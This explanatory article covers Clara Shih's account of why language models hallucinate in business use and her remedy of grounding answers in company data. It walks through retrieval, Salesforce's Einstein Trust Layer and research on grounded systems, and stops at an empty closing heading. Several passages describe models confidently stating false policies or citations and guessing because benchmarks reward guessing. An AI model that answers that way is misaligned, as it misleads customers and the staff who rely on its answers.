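# Clara Shih on hallucination, accuracy and grounding business AI in company data

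## Who Clara Shih is and what she said goes wrong with language models in business

Clara Shih is a technology executive who ran the artificial intelligence division of Salesforce from 2023 to November 2024. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which holds a company's records of its customers, sales and support cases. TIME put the number of its corporate customers at 150,000. Many companies were deciding at the time whether they could trust a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that runs ChatGPT, with their customers. Shih told them that the models produce falsehoods when they lack good information about the business, and that the way to combat this was to supply that information.

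Shih first worked at Salesforce from 2006 to 2009, leading the team that built its app platform. In her Stanford lecture *What No One Tells You About Entrepreneurship*, Shih (2024) described how she and Steve Garrity then founded Hearsay Systems, which she ran for eleven years. Hearsay's software helps insurers and financial firms comply with regulations when they use social media. She returned to Salesforce in 2020 to head Service Cloud, its line of customer support products, and in May 2023 Salesforce introduced her as the "newly named" CEO of Salesforce AI. In November 2024 she moved to Meta to lead a new group building AI tools for businesses, according to Xinhua's *Meta hires Salesforce's AI chief to lead new business AI group* (2024). Angelo (2026) reported in *You feel radicalized* that by April 2026 she had left that post, become an adviser to Meta, and launched the New Work Foundation,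 a nonprofit that helps young people find jobs and learn to use AI.

Shih became interested in language models in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, when a delegation from the fashion house Gucci visited Salesforce to ask for "high-touch, very accurate" AI to assist its service staff. She told VentureBeat that Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, proposed a large language model at that meeting. She had never heard of such a thing and remembered thinking, "This is like a fairy tale."

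### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

An LLM is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers repeatedly adjust the model so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in the training text.

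Suppose an online shop connects an off-the-shelf model to its help page, and a customer asks whether she can return a pair of headphones. The shop accepts only unopened goods, returned within fourteen days. The model's training text may have contained that rule once among millions of pages, or not at all, but it did contain the returns policies of many other shops, most of them similar. So after the words "You can return your headphones within", the model might give "30" a probability of 60% and "14" a probability of 15% (these numbers are invented), and the customer reads a polite promise of thirty days and a full refund. The answer is grammatical because almost all the training text was, but no step in the process looked up the shop's policy.

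This is usually called hallucination, meaning fluent model output that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. *Solving AI Hallucinations* (2023), MIT Technology Review's notice for a conference talk, used the word only for cases where models fabricate information. The wider definition suits business use better, because a company can also get a false answer from a model that has accurately copied an outdated document.

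The tone of such an answer doesn't show that it is wrong. An article on Salesforce's website quotes Kathy Baxter, an architect in the company's ethical AI practice, as saying that generative AI gives its answers "incredibly confidently", which makes it hard for people to know which ones to trust. The shop's staff may learn of the thirty-day promise only when the parcel arrives on day twenty-five.

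### Bad data and missing context

Shih named two causes of hallucination at different times. She gave the first, poor data, in a Salesforce interview on 18 May 2023. She said that data is fuel for AI and that without trusted, high-quality data the result is "garbage in, garbage out". When AI draws on sources that are "irrelevant, unrepresentative, or incomplete", she said, it can produce bias, hallucinations and toxic output. She added that 41% of business leaders do not understand their own data because it is too complex.

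For the shop, an irrelevant source would be the returns policy of its German branch. An unrepresentative one would be old support chats with premium members, who get sixty days. An incomplete one would be a help article that gives the fourteen days but omits the condition about unopened goods. Shih's phrase does not make clear whether she meant the text that developers use to train a model or the records that a company gives it with each question. The difference matters because a shop can correct a help article in an afternoon but cannot correct the training text of a model it rents.

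In the same answer, Shih went straight on to discuss Data Cloud, the Salesforce product that combines a company's scattered data so that AI and staff can use it. Because she was selling the remedy she recommended, her account of how well it works needs support from people who weren't selling it.

Salesforce had publicly cited the second cause, missing context, before Shih did. Patrick Stokes, a Salesforce marketing executive, said at a company event in June 2023 that hallucinations occur when a model doesn't have enough information to answer a question, so it answers as best it can and may be wrong, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce moves forward with secure, private generative AI*. Shih gave the same explanation that September in her keynote at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, recorded as *The AI + Data Copilot Revolution feat. Gucci and SiriusXM*. She told customers that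 the more context the models get, "the less the model will hallucinate", because they then don't have to make things up.

Shih gave her fullest statement in a February 2024 interview for CXOTalk's *Practical AI for the Enterprise*. She said that any customer who uses generative AI "out of the box", without connecting it to a sound data strategy, soon finds that the answers are poor and that there is "a very high hallucination rate". She said the way to combat hallucination was to give the model context so that it "doesn't feel like it has to make it up". The wording is loose, since a model feels no such obligation and calculates a likely continuation whether or not it has been given the relevant fact. Without that fact, the most likely continuation is what other companies' documents would have said.

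Shih gave no figure for the "very high" rate and named no test her customers had used to measure it. She said that when Salesforce showed customers the output with Data Cloud connected, the difference "kind of speaks for itself", which describes a sales demonstration. According to an undated article on the company's website, chatbots make such mistakes "up to 20% of the time", but that is Salesforce's figure for generative chatbots in general, not hers. Her claim is best read as the report of someone who had watched many companies try the technology, which makes it believable as to direction but no basis for estimating size.

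The two causes can produce the same wrong sentence. If nobody gave the model the shop's policy, the context is missing, and the thirty days come from other shops' pages. If the model received a policy page from 2021, when the shop still allowed thirty days, the data are bad and the model has reproduced them correctly. Connecting the model to the help pages fixes only the missing context. It may even make bad data harder to notice, because the answer is now based on a company document.

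Shih touched on both in the CXOTalk interview but did not distinguish them. In her example, a customer whose wireless router has stopped working describes the steps they have already tried and which lights are flashing. A model that has the right support article can draft the answer at once. But she added that many companies have more complicated products, and their articles may not be "complete or fully up to date". She said Data Cloud could help with that too. It would help where the correct information is in another system, such as an engineer's notes or last month's support chats. Where nobody in the company has written the answer down, or where two systems hold conflicting versions, someone still has to decide what is true.

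In late 2023, Shih said on stage that companies under pressure from their boards "sometimes take an LLM and slap it on their data". This is a complaint about bad data, because the companies had supplied data without carefully choosing or preparing it. The phrase "recipe for hallucinations", which follows the quotation in Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023), is the host's comment, not Shih's.

She also pointed to the internet, which models learn from, as a source of error that customers cannot correct. In an interview before the 2024 US elections, she spoke of "all the toxic, inaccurate information out there" and concluded that companies need guardrails to improve accuracy (McKinsey's *Approaching generative AI with a beginner’s mindset*). In her earlier Dreamforce keynote, she had named hate speech, bias and toxicity as the internet's faults, but not inaccuracy.

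Missing context cannot fully explain invented answers, however. A model that lacks a shop's returns policy can output "I don't have that shop's policy", and developers train models to do so in some situations. An invented policy therefore requires both missing information and a tendency to answer anyway. Shih's diagnosis deals with the missing information, which a company can address with its own records, while the tendency to answer is mostly the responsibility of the firms that train the models.

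### What companies meant by trust

By Shih's account, false answers were seldom customers' first worry. In May 2023 she said that almost every customer feared leaking sensitive company data, and that many chief information officers had blocked ChatGPT for that reason. At Dreamforce that September she told reporters that the concerns customers raise are "always around trust", which she described as data security, governance, ethics and responsibility (ITPro's *AI, hallucinations and Foo Fighters at Dreamforce 2023*). In the McKinsey interview she sorted the risks of AI into "four Ds": data privacy, disinformation, discrimination and displacement of workers. Hallucination is not among them. Disinformation is the closest, but she had in mind people using AI to spread falsehoods around an election, not a support bot misstating a refund rule.

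Axios' *Salesforce pitches a safer AI for business* (2023) reported that in June 2023 Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, spoke of an "AI trust gap" and listed hallucinations among the five biggest problems with leading models, along with lack of privacy, lack of data control, bias and toxicity. He was blunter than Shih, saying of hallucinations at Dreamforce, "I call them lies." Shih's talk of missing context describes the fault better, because a lie requires an intention to deceive and a model can predict the next word without one.

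Shih drew her clearest distinction between two kinds of trust in AI in July 2024, on stage at a Fortune conference in Utah. The moderator said companies found generative AI very unreliable, were getting frustrated and were afraid to deploy it at scale. Shih replied that the trust he was describing concerned hallucinations and toxic output, and that Salesforce had built its Einstein Trust Layer, a set of safeguards around each call to a model, to deal with those problems along with data security and privacy. She then raised what she called a broader question: "do I trust AI to drive business outcomes"? A company could have its security and privacy questions answered and still not know. She said she had seen many customers struggle with this, and that the projects were expensive (Fortune's *Brainstorm Tech 2024* has the full exchange).

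The magazine's own article on the session, *Salesforce’s AI chief says the company uses its Einstein products internally* (Goldman, 2024), credits Shih with saying that unreliability frustrates companies and keeps many of them from releasing AI products widely. In the transcript, the moderator made those points. Shih did not dispute them, but the difficulty she described in her reply was getting a measurable return. A reader of the article alone would think that she had named hallucination as the main obstacle.

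"Trust is contextual," she said. Her examples were a sales manager asking whether to trust AI to pick the customers to call this quarter, and a head of support asking whether to trust it to answer customers' questions so that staff can focus on harder cases. She thought specific requirements like these were easier to meet than the demand for an AI that can do everything. That makes sense, because a company can gather the documents for one narrow task and check the AI's answers against cases it has already settled.

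Business outcomes are a poor test of whether an answer is true, though. For customer service, she had recommended that CXOTalk's audience measure average handling time, the share of problems solved on first contact, and customer satisfaction. The shop's invented thirty-day policy would do well on all three at first, because the reply is instant, the case closes and the customer is pleased. The problem appears weeks later, when the customer tries to return the headphones and the shop must either honour a promise it never made or tell the customer that its own help page was wrong.

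## Her remedy: answers grounded in company data

Shih's remedy was to give the model the relevant, trusted information it lacked along with the question, so that it would base its answer on that information. The industry calls this grounding. When a search step finds the information and adds it to the prompt, engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The best argument for the method, which doesn't depend on anything Salesforce sells, is that training a bigger model on more text cannot give it information that was never in the text. *Minimizing Hallucination in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a Stanford lecture by Lam and Semnani, lists rarely mentioned facts, new information and private information as kinds of information that language models lack. A company's support articles can be all three at once. If a router maker changes its reset procedure and tells only its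 own staff, no model on the market will have been trained on the new procedure by the next day, but a search of the maker's articles will find it.

Shih added a commercial argument on the Fortune stage in July 2024, saying that Salesforce's customers had spent years putting their "trusted data" and business processes into its software, which made "ideal grounding" for AI. The software also holds information about who is asking. When she wanted to know about parental leave for someone she was trying to hire, she typed the question into Salesforce's employee portal, and the system took into account that she and the recruit were both in California. A model without that context could have given her another state's rules. But the argument covers only the data a company keeps in Salesforce, and Shih said in the same session that every company has several separate stores of data, according to Fortune's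 transcript.

### The router question, step by step

In the CXOTalk interview, Shih's router example covered only the customer's question, the articles that match it, and the answer. Salesforce's training material describes the steps in between, using the example of Jessica, a fictional support employee at a credit card company. The same steps work for a broken router.

The process starts with a prompt template, a set of written instructions with blanks. According to Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey*, the software first fills in the customer's details, such as name, address and years as a customer, and adds the conversation so far. It retrieves only data that the employee has permission to see. For the router, a company would also want the template to include the model number and purchase date.

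The system then searches for articles. According to Salesforce, it has already cut the documents into small pieces and turned each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the customer's question the same way and looks for the pieces whose numbers are closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, divided by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors.

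Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question "my box keeps blinking orange" becomes (0.8, 0.6). A passage headed "Amber indicator: no connection" becomes (0.6, 0.8), and one about paying bills becomes (−0.6, 0.8). Each list has a length of 1, so the division changes nothing. The first passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the search picks the first even though it shares no words with the question. Salesforce combines this method with keyword search, which helps with exact strings such as model numbers. In one of its products, the search passes on one to five articles, according to Salesforce's *Article Answers*.

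The prompt now contains the question, the customer's record and the relevant passage. Before the prompt leaves Salesforce, software replaces names, addresses and other sensitive details with placeholders such as NAME_1. The software then adds instructions known as prompt defense, including one not to generate answers for which the model has no data. Supplying context doesn't remove the model's tendency to answer anyway. The instruction is meant to curb that tendency, but a model can fail to follow it.

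An outside model, OpenAI's in Jessica's case, then writes the draft. In Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey*, the draft comes back with the placeholders still in it and a link to the source article at the bottom. Salesforce's software scores the text for toxic language, puts the real names back and shows the result to Jessica, who can send it, edit it or ignore it.

The customer's record goes into the prompt before the articles do, and the source link arrives with the draft, before the toxicity check. Salesforce's technical account *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (October 2023) gives the same general sequence but lists search by meaning as something the company was still working on. In December, Salesforce (2023) announced that the database for this search would enter a pilot in February 2024, the month of Shih's interview. The customers she described as already getting answers from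 their articles were therefore probably using a simpler search.

Jessica's example also shows how much depends on the template. Hers instructs the model to ask for details and not to offer any specific solution. A router customer would therefore get a polite question, and the company would have to rewrite that instruction to get the instant answer Shih described. Even in this showcase, the draft departs slightly from the record. The prompt lists the customer's history as five years, but the reply thanks him for "5+ years". That difference is harmless, but a similar imprecision about a warranty period would matter.

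### What each safeguard is for

Most of these steps belong to the Einstein Trust Layer, but only some of its features concern accuracy. Grounding supplies the facts, and the instruction not to guess discourages the model from making things up. Citations let a reader check the draft against the article more quickly, though they don't prove that the article supports the cited sentence.

Masking and zero retention protect privacy. Under its zero-retention agreements, Salesforce requires outside model companies to keep neither the prompt nor the response. Shih told CXOTalk that this was perhaps the most important feature, which fits her account of customers worrying about leaks first.

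The toxicity check looks for hateful, violent, sexual or profane language, not factual errors, so a polite reply with the wrong reset procedure would pass. In October 2023 it combined a list of profanity rules with a model trained on 2.3 million prompts, and it scored only English text. Shih calls the check a "filter", which may overstate what it does, since Salesforce describes it as returning a score with the draft to the application that requested the draft.

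The audit trail stores the original prompt, the unedited draft, the toxicity scores and what the employee did with the text. If an answer is false, an investigator can use these records to find out whether the search picked the wrong article, the article was out of date, or the model departed from a correct one. Each fault needs a different repair. The audit trail does not stop a false answer from reaching the customer.

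Privacy and accuracy can also conflict. Salesforce's *Explore LLM Data Masking* gives the example of a ten-digit order number that the software mistakes for a US phone number and hides, so the model cannot summarise the order properly. The same could happen to a router's serial number. Shih said that customers cannot turn off zero retention or the audit trail, and she described masking as built into the technology as well. But administrators can adjust masking, and Salesforce now disables it for AI agents, which carry out steps themselves, while keeping it available for features that draft replies for staff.

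### Grounding, examples and fine-tuning

Besides grounding, Shih recommended two other ways of using company data, few-shot examples and fine-tuning. A language model's next word depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Grounding adds facts to the prompt, while few-shot examples add a handful of solved cases for the model to imitate. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples.

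For the router maker, grounding means adding the article on amber lights to the prompt. Few-shot prompting means adding three old chats in which the employee first asked about the lights and then suggested one step at a time, so that the model follows the same pattern. Fine-tuning means training the model on thousands of such chats until it replies that way without examples in the prompt.

Grounding works well for facts that change. When the reset procedure changes, someone corrects one article and the next answer can use it, whereas a fine-tuned model may keep giving the old procedure until the company trains it again. A grounded answer can also cite the document it used. Fine-tuning is better for lasting behavior, such as following a house style or asking questions in a set order.

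Salesforce went further than Shih, saying in its December 2023 announcement that its new database would "remove the need to fine-tune LLMs". Alice Steinglass, who ran Salesforce's platform, had been more careful that autumn, telling SiliconANGLE that "in a lot of cases" customers don't need to train a model on their own data. Shih kept fine-tuning on her list. She said in the McKinsey interview that companies moving from pilot to full use were fine-tuning smaller models because these ran faster and cost less, which is a reason to fine-tune even if grounding supplies every fact. Douwe Kiela, who helped create RAG and now has a company built on it, also treats the choice between grounding and fine-tuning as a false one in Madrona's *RAG Inventor Talks Agents, Grounded AI, and Enterprise Impact*.

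In July 2024 Shih described Salesforce as another source of training material. She called it "a database of customer outcomes" because it records which sales closed and which marketing campaigns worked. Companies could use the successes as few-shot examples or for fine-tuning, and could also use the outcomes as a training signal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings to make a model more likely to produce the kinds of output they prefer. Shih thought that "you can only get so far" with ratings, and that sales and conversion data could improve a model continually. She had apparently made the same case in March 2024 on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, where, according to TubeGraph's summary, she called such data a "reward function".

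This could well produce better sales emails, but it is doubtful as a cure for hallucination. If a made-up promise about returns wins the online shop more orders than its real rule, training on orders will favour the made-up promise. A company would also have to count returns, complaints and corrections.

### From ten minutes to many months

Shih told CXOTalk that the typical customer began by making the mistake of buying a business version of ChatGPT or Google's Bard. The company then didn't know what to do with it, and few employees used it. She then described a series of stages, each giving the model access to more of the company.

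The first is a ready-made feature, usually suggested replies or case summaries for support staff. Salesforce has already written the prompts, and the answers draw on the customer's existing knowledge articles. Shih said companies had switched this on "literally in ten minutes" and then tried to stump it with difficult questions. In the McKinsey interview, she credited suggested replies with cutting the average time to resolve a support issue by 10 to 20 percent.

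Customers who liked the results would then edit the prompts in a tool called Prompt Builder. They could add their brand's tone of voice and refer to fields in their own records, so that the router reply might account for the customer's service plan. They could also write prompts for tasks Salesforce had not thought of, and test one version against another.

At the next stage, the customer brings in data from outside Salesforce through Data Cloud. Shih's examples were phone systems, records of website visits and software for managing orders and stock. Data Cloud connects to data warehouses such as Snowflake and Google BigQuery and combines their data without replacing them. The router owner may appear under her name in the support system and under an account number in billing, and the two records have to be matched. The material includes emails, call transcripts and manuals as well as tables.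 Shih estimated that less than 20 percent of a company's data fits into a traditional database. Salesforce has since renamed the product Data 360. In SuperDataScience's *Without Trusted Context, Agents are Stupid*, Salesforce executive Rahul Auradkar calls it "the grounding engine" for AI agents.

In the last stage, the AI acts in other systems through MuleSoft, a Salesforce product that connects them. In the router example, it might order a replacement as well as explain the lights. Errors are then more serious, because a wrong answer can lead the AI to ship the wrong thing.

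Each stage after the first requires another Salesforce tool, so the list is also a sales plan. It was partly a forecast too, because Prompt Builder was not due out until 29 February 2024, twenty days after the interview appeared, and Shih said that only a small number of customers had put even one use into operation.

The ten minutes also seem at odds with her statement that customers need a "multi-month data harmonization strategy". Her answer was to do both at once, starting the data project as soon as possible and getting some value from AI in the meantime. This works if the first use needs only articles that are already in good order. The ten minutes cover turning the feature on, but not the years spent writing and correcting those articles. Salesforce has become more cautious about the set-up. In *Test your way to smarter Service Replies*, it tells administrators that prompts using company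 knowledge are more accurate but "a little trickier to set up", since they must first create a library of material and assign it to the feature.

If a company runs both in parallel, the quick feature will draw on articles that the long project has yet to complete and correct, a drawback Shih didn't discuss. A sensible company would begin with subjects on which its articles are reliable. Salesforce's *Configure and Use Service Replies for Chat* now shows administrators how to do this, using the example of a fictional administrator who gives the feature only the articles tagged for set-up and troubleshooting.

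### Why a narrow task is easier

Such a restriction fits Shih's view that a specific business task is easier to make trustworthy than an AI that does "absolutely everything". The Fortune moderator had raised the idea, noting that a sales tool doesn't have to plan a child's birthday party. In the McKinsey interview, Shih said a company could apply it on a larger scale by having several "digital workers", each using RAG on a different set of data, which she said "increases their focus and accuracy".

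This is to be expected, because a search for the nearest passage always returns something, even when nothing in the collection answers the question. If the collection covers forty products, the nearest passage on blinking lights may belong to a different router, and the model will then cite a real source but describe the wrong product. That error cannot happen if the collection contains only one product's articles. Shih was also interested in narrowing the model itself. In VentureBeat's *Salesforce AI CEO Clara Shih says AI is a moving target*, she mentioned experiments with small models for specific domains.

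But customers don't keep to one subject. The owner of the broken router may want to know how to fix it, whether the warranty covers it and whether she can have this month's fee back. Shih said in the McKinsey interview that customers don't want to be "bumped from department to department" and would rather deal with someone who knows everything about them and the company's products. Several narrow AIs could recreate the departments she wanted to get rid of. She expected some of them to work with one another, as they would with a human colleague. Something must then decide which AI gets each question. If the refund request goes to the troubleshooting AI, the prompt may not include the refund policy, even if it is in the company's records.

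## Does grounding make the answers accurate?

The results Shih cited for Salesforce's AI measure speed. In July 2024 she told the Fortune conference about a global clothing retailer that couldn't hire and keep enough support staff during the pandemic. After it began using Einstein, Salesforce's AI platform, it resolved support issues in 15% less time. She said Salesforce itself had saved more than 50,000 hours of staff time. According to Fortune's transcript, that total covered other AI tools as well as the company's own.

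She gave no error rate in that session or in her CXOTalk interview five months earlier. In the interview she mentioned a larger saving, saying that support staff who used to spend forty minutes on a case now spent ten. That would be a 75% cut, but she named no customer that had measured it.

If most of the AI's drafts were wrong and staff noticed, they would save little time because they would have to rewrite the drafts. But staff save the most time when they send drafts without reading them, even if the drafts are wrong.

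### Why some errors remain

A calculation with invented numbers shows how grounding can reduce errors a great deal without ending them. Suppose a router maker's customers ask 1,000 questions. The search finds the right article for 90% of them, and the model errs on 2% of those. For the other 10% the search returns the wrong article, and the model errs on 40%. The total error rate is then

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 1.8% + 4% = 5.8%.

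If the same model would have got 40% of all the questions wrong without any articles, grounding has cut the number of wrong answers from 400 to 58. Customers who saw a change like that would agree with Shih that the difference is obvious. But 58 people still get a wrong answer, including 40 of the 100 for whom the search failed.

The company can use the same calculation to decide what to fix. If the search finds the right article 95% of the time, the error rate falls to 3.9%. If instead the model misreads correct articles half as often, the rate falls only to 4.9%. If instead the model replies more often that it has no answer, so that it errs on 10% of failed searches rather than 40%, the rate falls to 2.8%.

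All of this assumes that the right article is also correct, which Shih conceded is not always so. Suppose that 5% of the articles the search correctly finds are outdated and that the model repeats them faithfully. The model then gets 45 more questions wrong, and the total error rate rises to about 10.2%. A better search or a better model won't prevent these errors, because the search found the right article and the model repeated it accurately. Conflicting articles cause a similar problem. The search may return both the old reset procedure and the new one, and unless one of them is dated, the model has no good way to choose.

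### Can better data remove hallucination?

Some researchers trace hallucination to the way developers build and train language models, which a company can't change by tidying its records. A month before Shih spoke at Dreamforce, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that some experts doubted developers could fix the problem. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender as saying "This isn't fixable." She argued that a language model only produces likely strings of words, so any true ones are true by chance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had predicted that June that within two years the problem would be in "a much, much better place" and people would no longer talk about it.

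People were still discussing hallucination 27 months later, when OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) called it "stubbornly hard to fully solve". The article accompanied a paper of the same title by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), which argues in detail for a view that competes with Shih's.

The paper begins with the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can reliably give a stranger's birthday only if the training text contained it often enough. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if every date in the text is correct.

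Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half false, and sort them by the probability the model gives each one, counting as true any statement above a set threshold. The model's error rate when it writes is then tied to its error rate when it sorts:

writing errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ.

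For a birthday, the ratio in brackets is tiny because there is one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from how often statements occur, and the paper argues that it is small after this stage of training. When a fact follows no pattern and was not in the training data, the error rate for sorting approaches one half, and nearly everything the model writes about such facts will be wrong unless it declines to answer.

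This supports Shih more than it first appears to, because a shop's fourteen-day returns rule is as arbitrary as a birthday, and putting it in the prompt means the model doesn't have to produce it from training. The paper also lists "garbage in, garbage out", the phrase Shih used in May 2023, as one of several causes of error. The proof shows that cleaner training text alone would not be enough to prevent errors.

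The second half of the paper poses a bigger problem for her account. After the first stage, developers train models further, partly to make them more truthful, and then compare them on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a small chance of being right does better by guessing. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

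"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. At 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right about the returns policy would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by answering, so it should say it doesn't know. Under the usual scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, it would average 0.6 points and should guess.

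Company data doesn't change that incentive. Kalai and colleagues accept that several studies have found fewer hallucinations with retrieval, but they point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails to produce a confident answer. Retrieval also doesn't help when the model already has all the information it needs. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered two or three. A later model from the same company, which works through problems in steps, counts correctly.

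OpenAI's figures for two of its models show how much willingness to abstain can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, answering 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. Its error rate was about two thirds lower, with nearly the same share of correct answers. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate one change in training.

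OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain, although no model will answer every question correctly. Bender seems to address a different question, whether a system that predicts words is suited to giving reliable answers at all. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states a middle position in its title. For a router maker, the size of the error rate matters more than whether it can reach zero, and a model that abstained on every question would make no errors but would be useless. In the calculation above, Shih's remedy gets 90% of the questions to the right article, and training largely determines the 40% error rate on the other 10%.

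### Tests of grounded systems

Lawyers have the best-documented experience with grounded AI from the years when Shih was at Salesforce. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool, and other sellers made similar promises. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with three such tools, all of which search a legal database before answering. They registered 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't later select the ones the tools answered badly, and they marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

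The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate, against 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and about 20% for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, gave no complete answer to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its direct answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and about 21% of Lexis's.

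When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, those from Westlaw and Practical Law were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Part of the improvement from grounding therefore came from answering less. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of grounding, because the commercial tools may have used models other than GPT-4.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each hallucination by comparing the answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. A hallucination could have more than one cause.

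| Contributing cause, as a share of each tool's hallucinations | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for instance because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning or in reading the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model went along with a mistake in the question | 6% | 0% | 3% |

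These are close to the faults in the router example. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis's tool found a source on moral turpitude, a different concept with a similar name. It also presented one California decision as good law while citing the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' rights to what they made in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the company being sued. Westlaw's main problem was misreading, so better data would have helped it less than it would have helped Lexis.

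A router maker should expect lower error rates than these. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and didn't present their figures as an estimate of errors in everyday legal work. A court's reasoning is also harder to summarize than a reset procedure, and the tools date from spring 2024.

The most direct challenge to Shih's Dreamforce claim that the more context a model gets, the less it will hallucinate comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes material that is merely relevant to a question from material that is enough to answer it. A help article that gives the fourteen-day limit for returns is relevant to a customer who has opened the box, but it isn't sufficient if it omits the rule about unopened goods. The researchers used a language model to sort questions from three public test sets by whether the context was sufficient.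 They had first checked the model against 115 examples labeled by people, and it was right 93% of the time.

With sufficient material, the large models of 2024 usually answered correctly, though they still made errors. With insufficient material, they often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined. Adding retrieved text of any kind made them decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is what grounding is supposed to achieve, since many of the new answers were right. But *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan's (2025) summary of their research, reports a much worse result for Gemma, a smaller model. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

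So a nearly relevant article can be worse than none. In the router example, the 40% error rate after a failed search might be higher than the error rate with no search. Joren and colleagues combined a check of whether the retrieved text was sufficient with the model's own confidence estimate, and withheld the answer when the two together looked poor. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%.

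Salesforce's own researchers, including Savarese, the company's chief scientist, ran the test closest to Shih's business. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled the Salesforce systems of two imaginary companies with more than 80,000 invented records. They then gave nine models 19 kinds of tasks, such as answering questions from help articles, routing support cases and checking price quotes. The models could search the records themselves.

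The best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58% at the company that sold to consumers when each request arrived complete. Its score fell to 30% when a simulated user revealed the details bit by bit, as real customers do. At the company that sold to other businesses, it dropped from 54% to 35%. The model scored 83% and 90% at the two companies for following set workflows on complete requests, but only about 35% on work that involved searching and interpreting text.

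These aren't hallucination rates, because a task could also fail when the agent gave no useful answer, and questions about help articles were scored by matching words, so a correct answer in different words lost points. All nine models are also at least a year and a half old, and current ones would very probably do better. The reason for the drop in conversation is more lasting. In nine of the 20 failed attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro that the researchers examined, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed. This is missing context, as Shih would say, but only the customer could supply it. Company data would not include details such as which lights are flashing on her router.

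By 2026 developers had built systems that search again when the first results are incomplete. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that splits a question into parts, searches for each and drafts an answer. A separate step then compares the draft and the retrieved passages with the question, lists anything missing and triggers another search. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches again with words such as "rashes" and finds the relevant note.

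They tested the system on 824 questions that each require several facts, with 2,676 documents to search. It answered 90.1% correctly even when it first had to work out which of four collections to search, and they reported a gain of up to 34% over ordinary retrieval. Google sells the system, a language model marked the answers, and the published result doesn't separate false answers from refusals in the remaining 9.9%. The questions cover general knowledge, such as the length of television finales, so the figure can't be applied to a support desk. Even so, the method addresses the failed searches that caused most of the errors in the router calculation.

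The check would help less with outdated articles. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, material can be sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, so a returns policy from 2021 would presumably pass.

Shih could reasonably answer most of this evidence by pointing out that she claimed only an improvement over a model without company data, which is less than LexisNexis promised. On the whole, the tests support her claim. But she was wrong to make it sound as if any additional context would help, because Gemma's results show that the wrong passage can make answers worse.

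### Salesforce's turn to fixed rules

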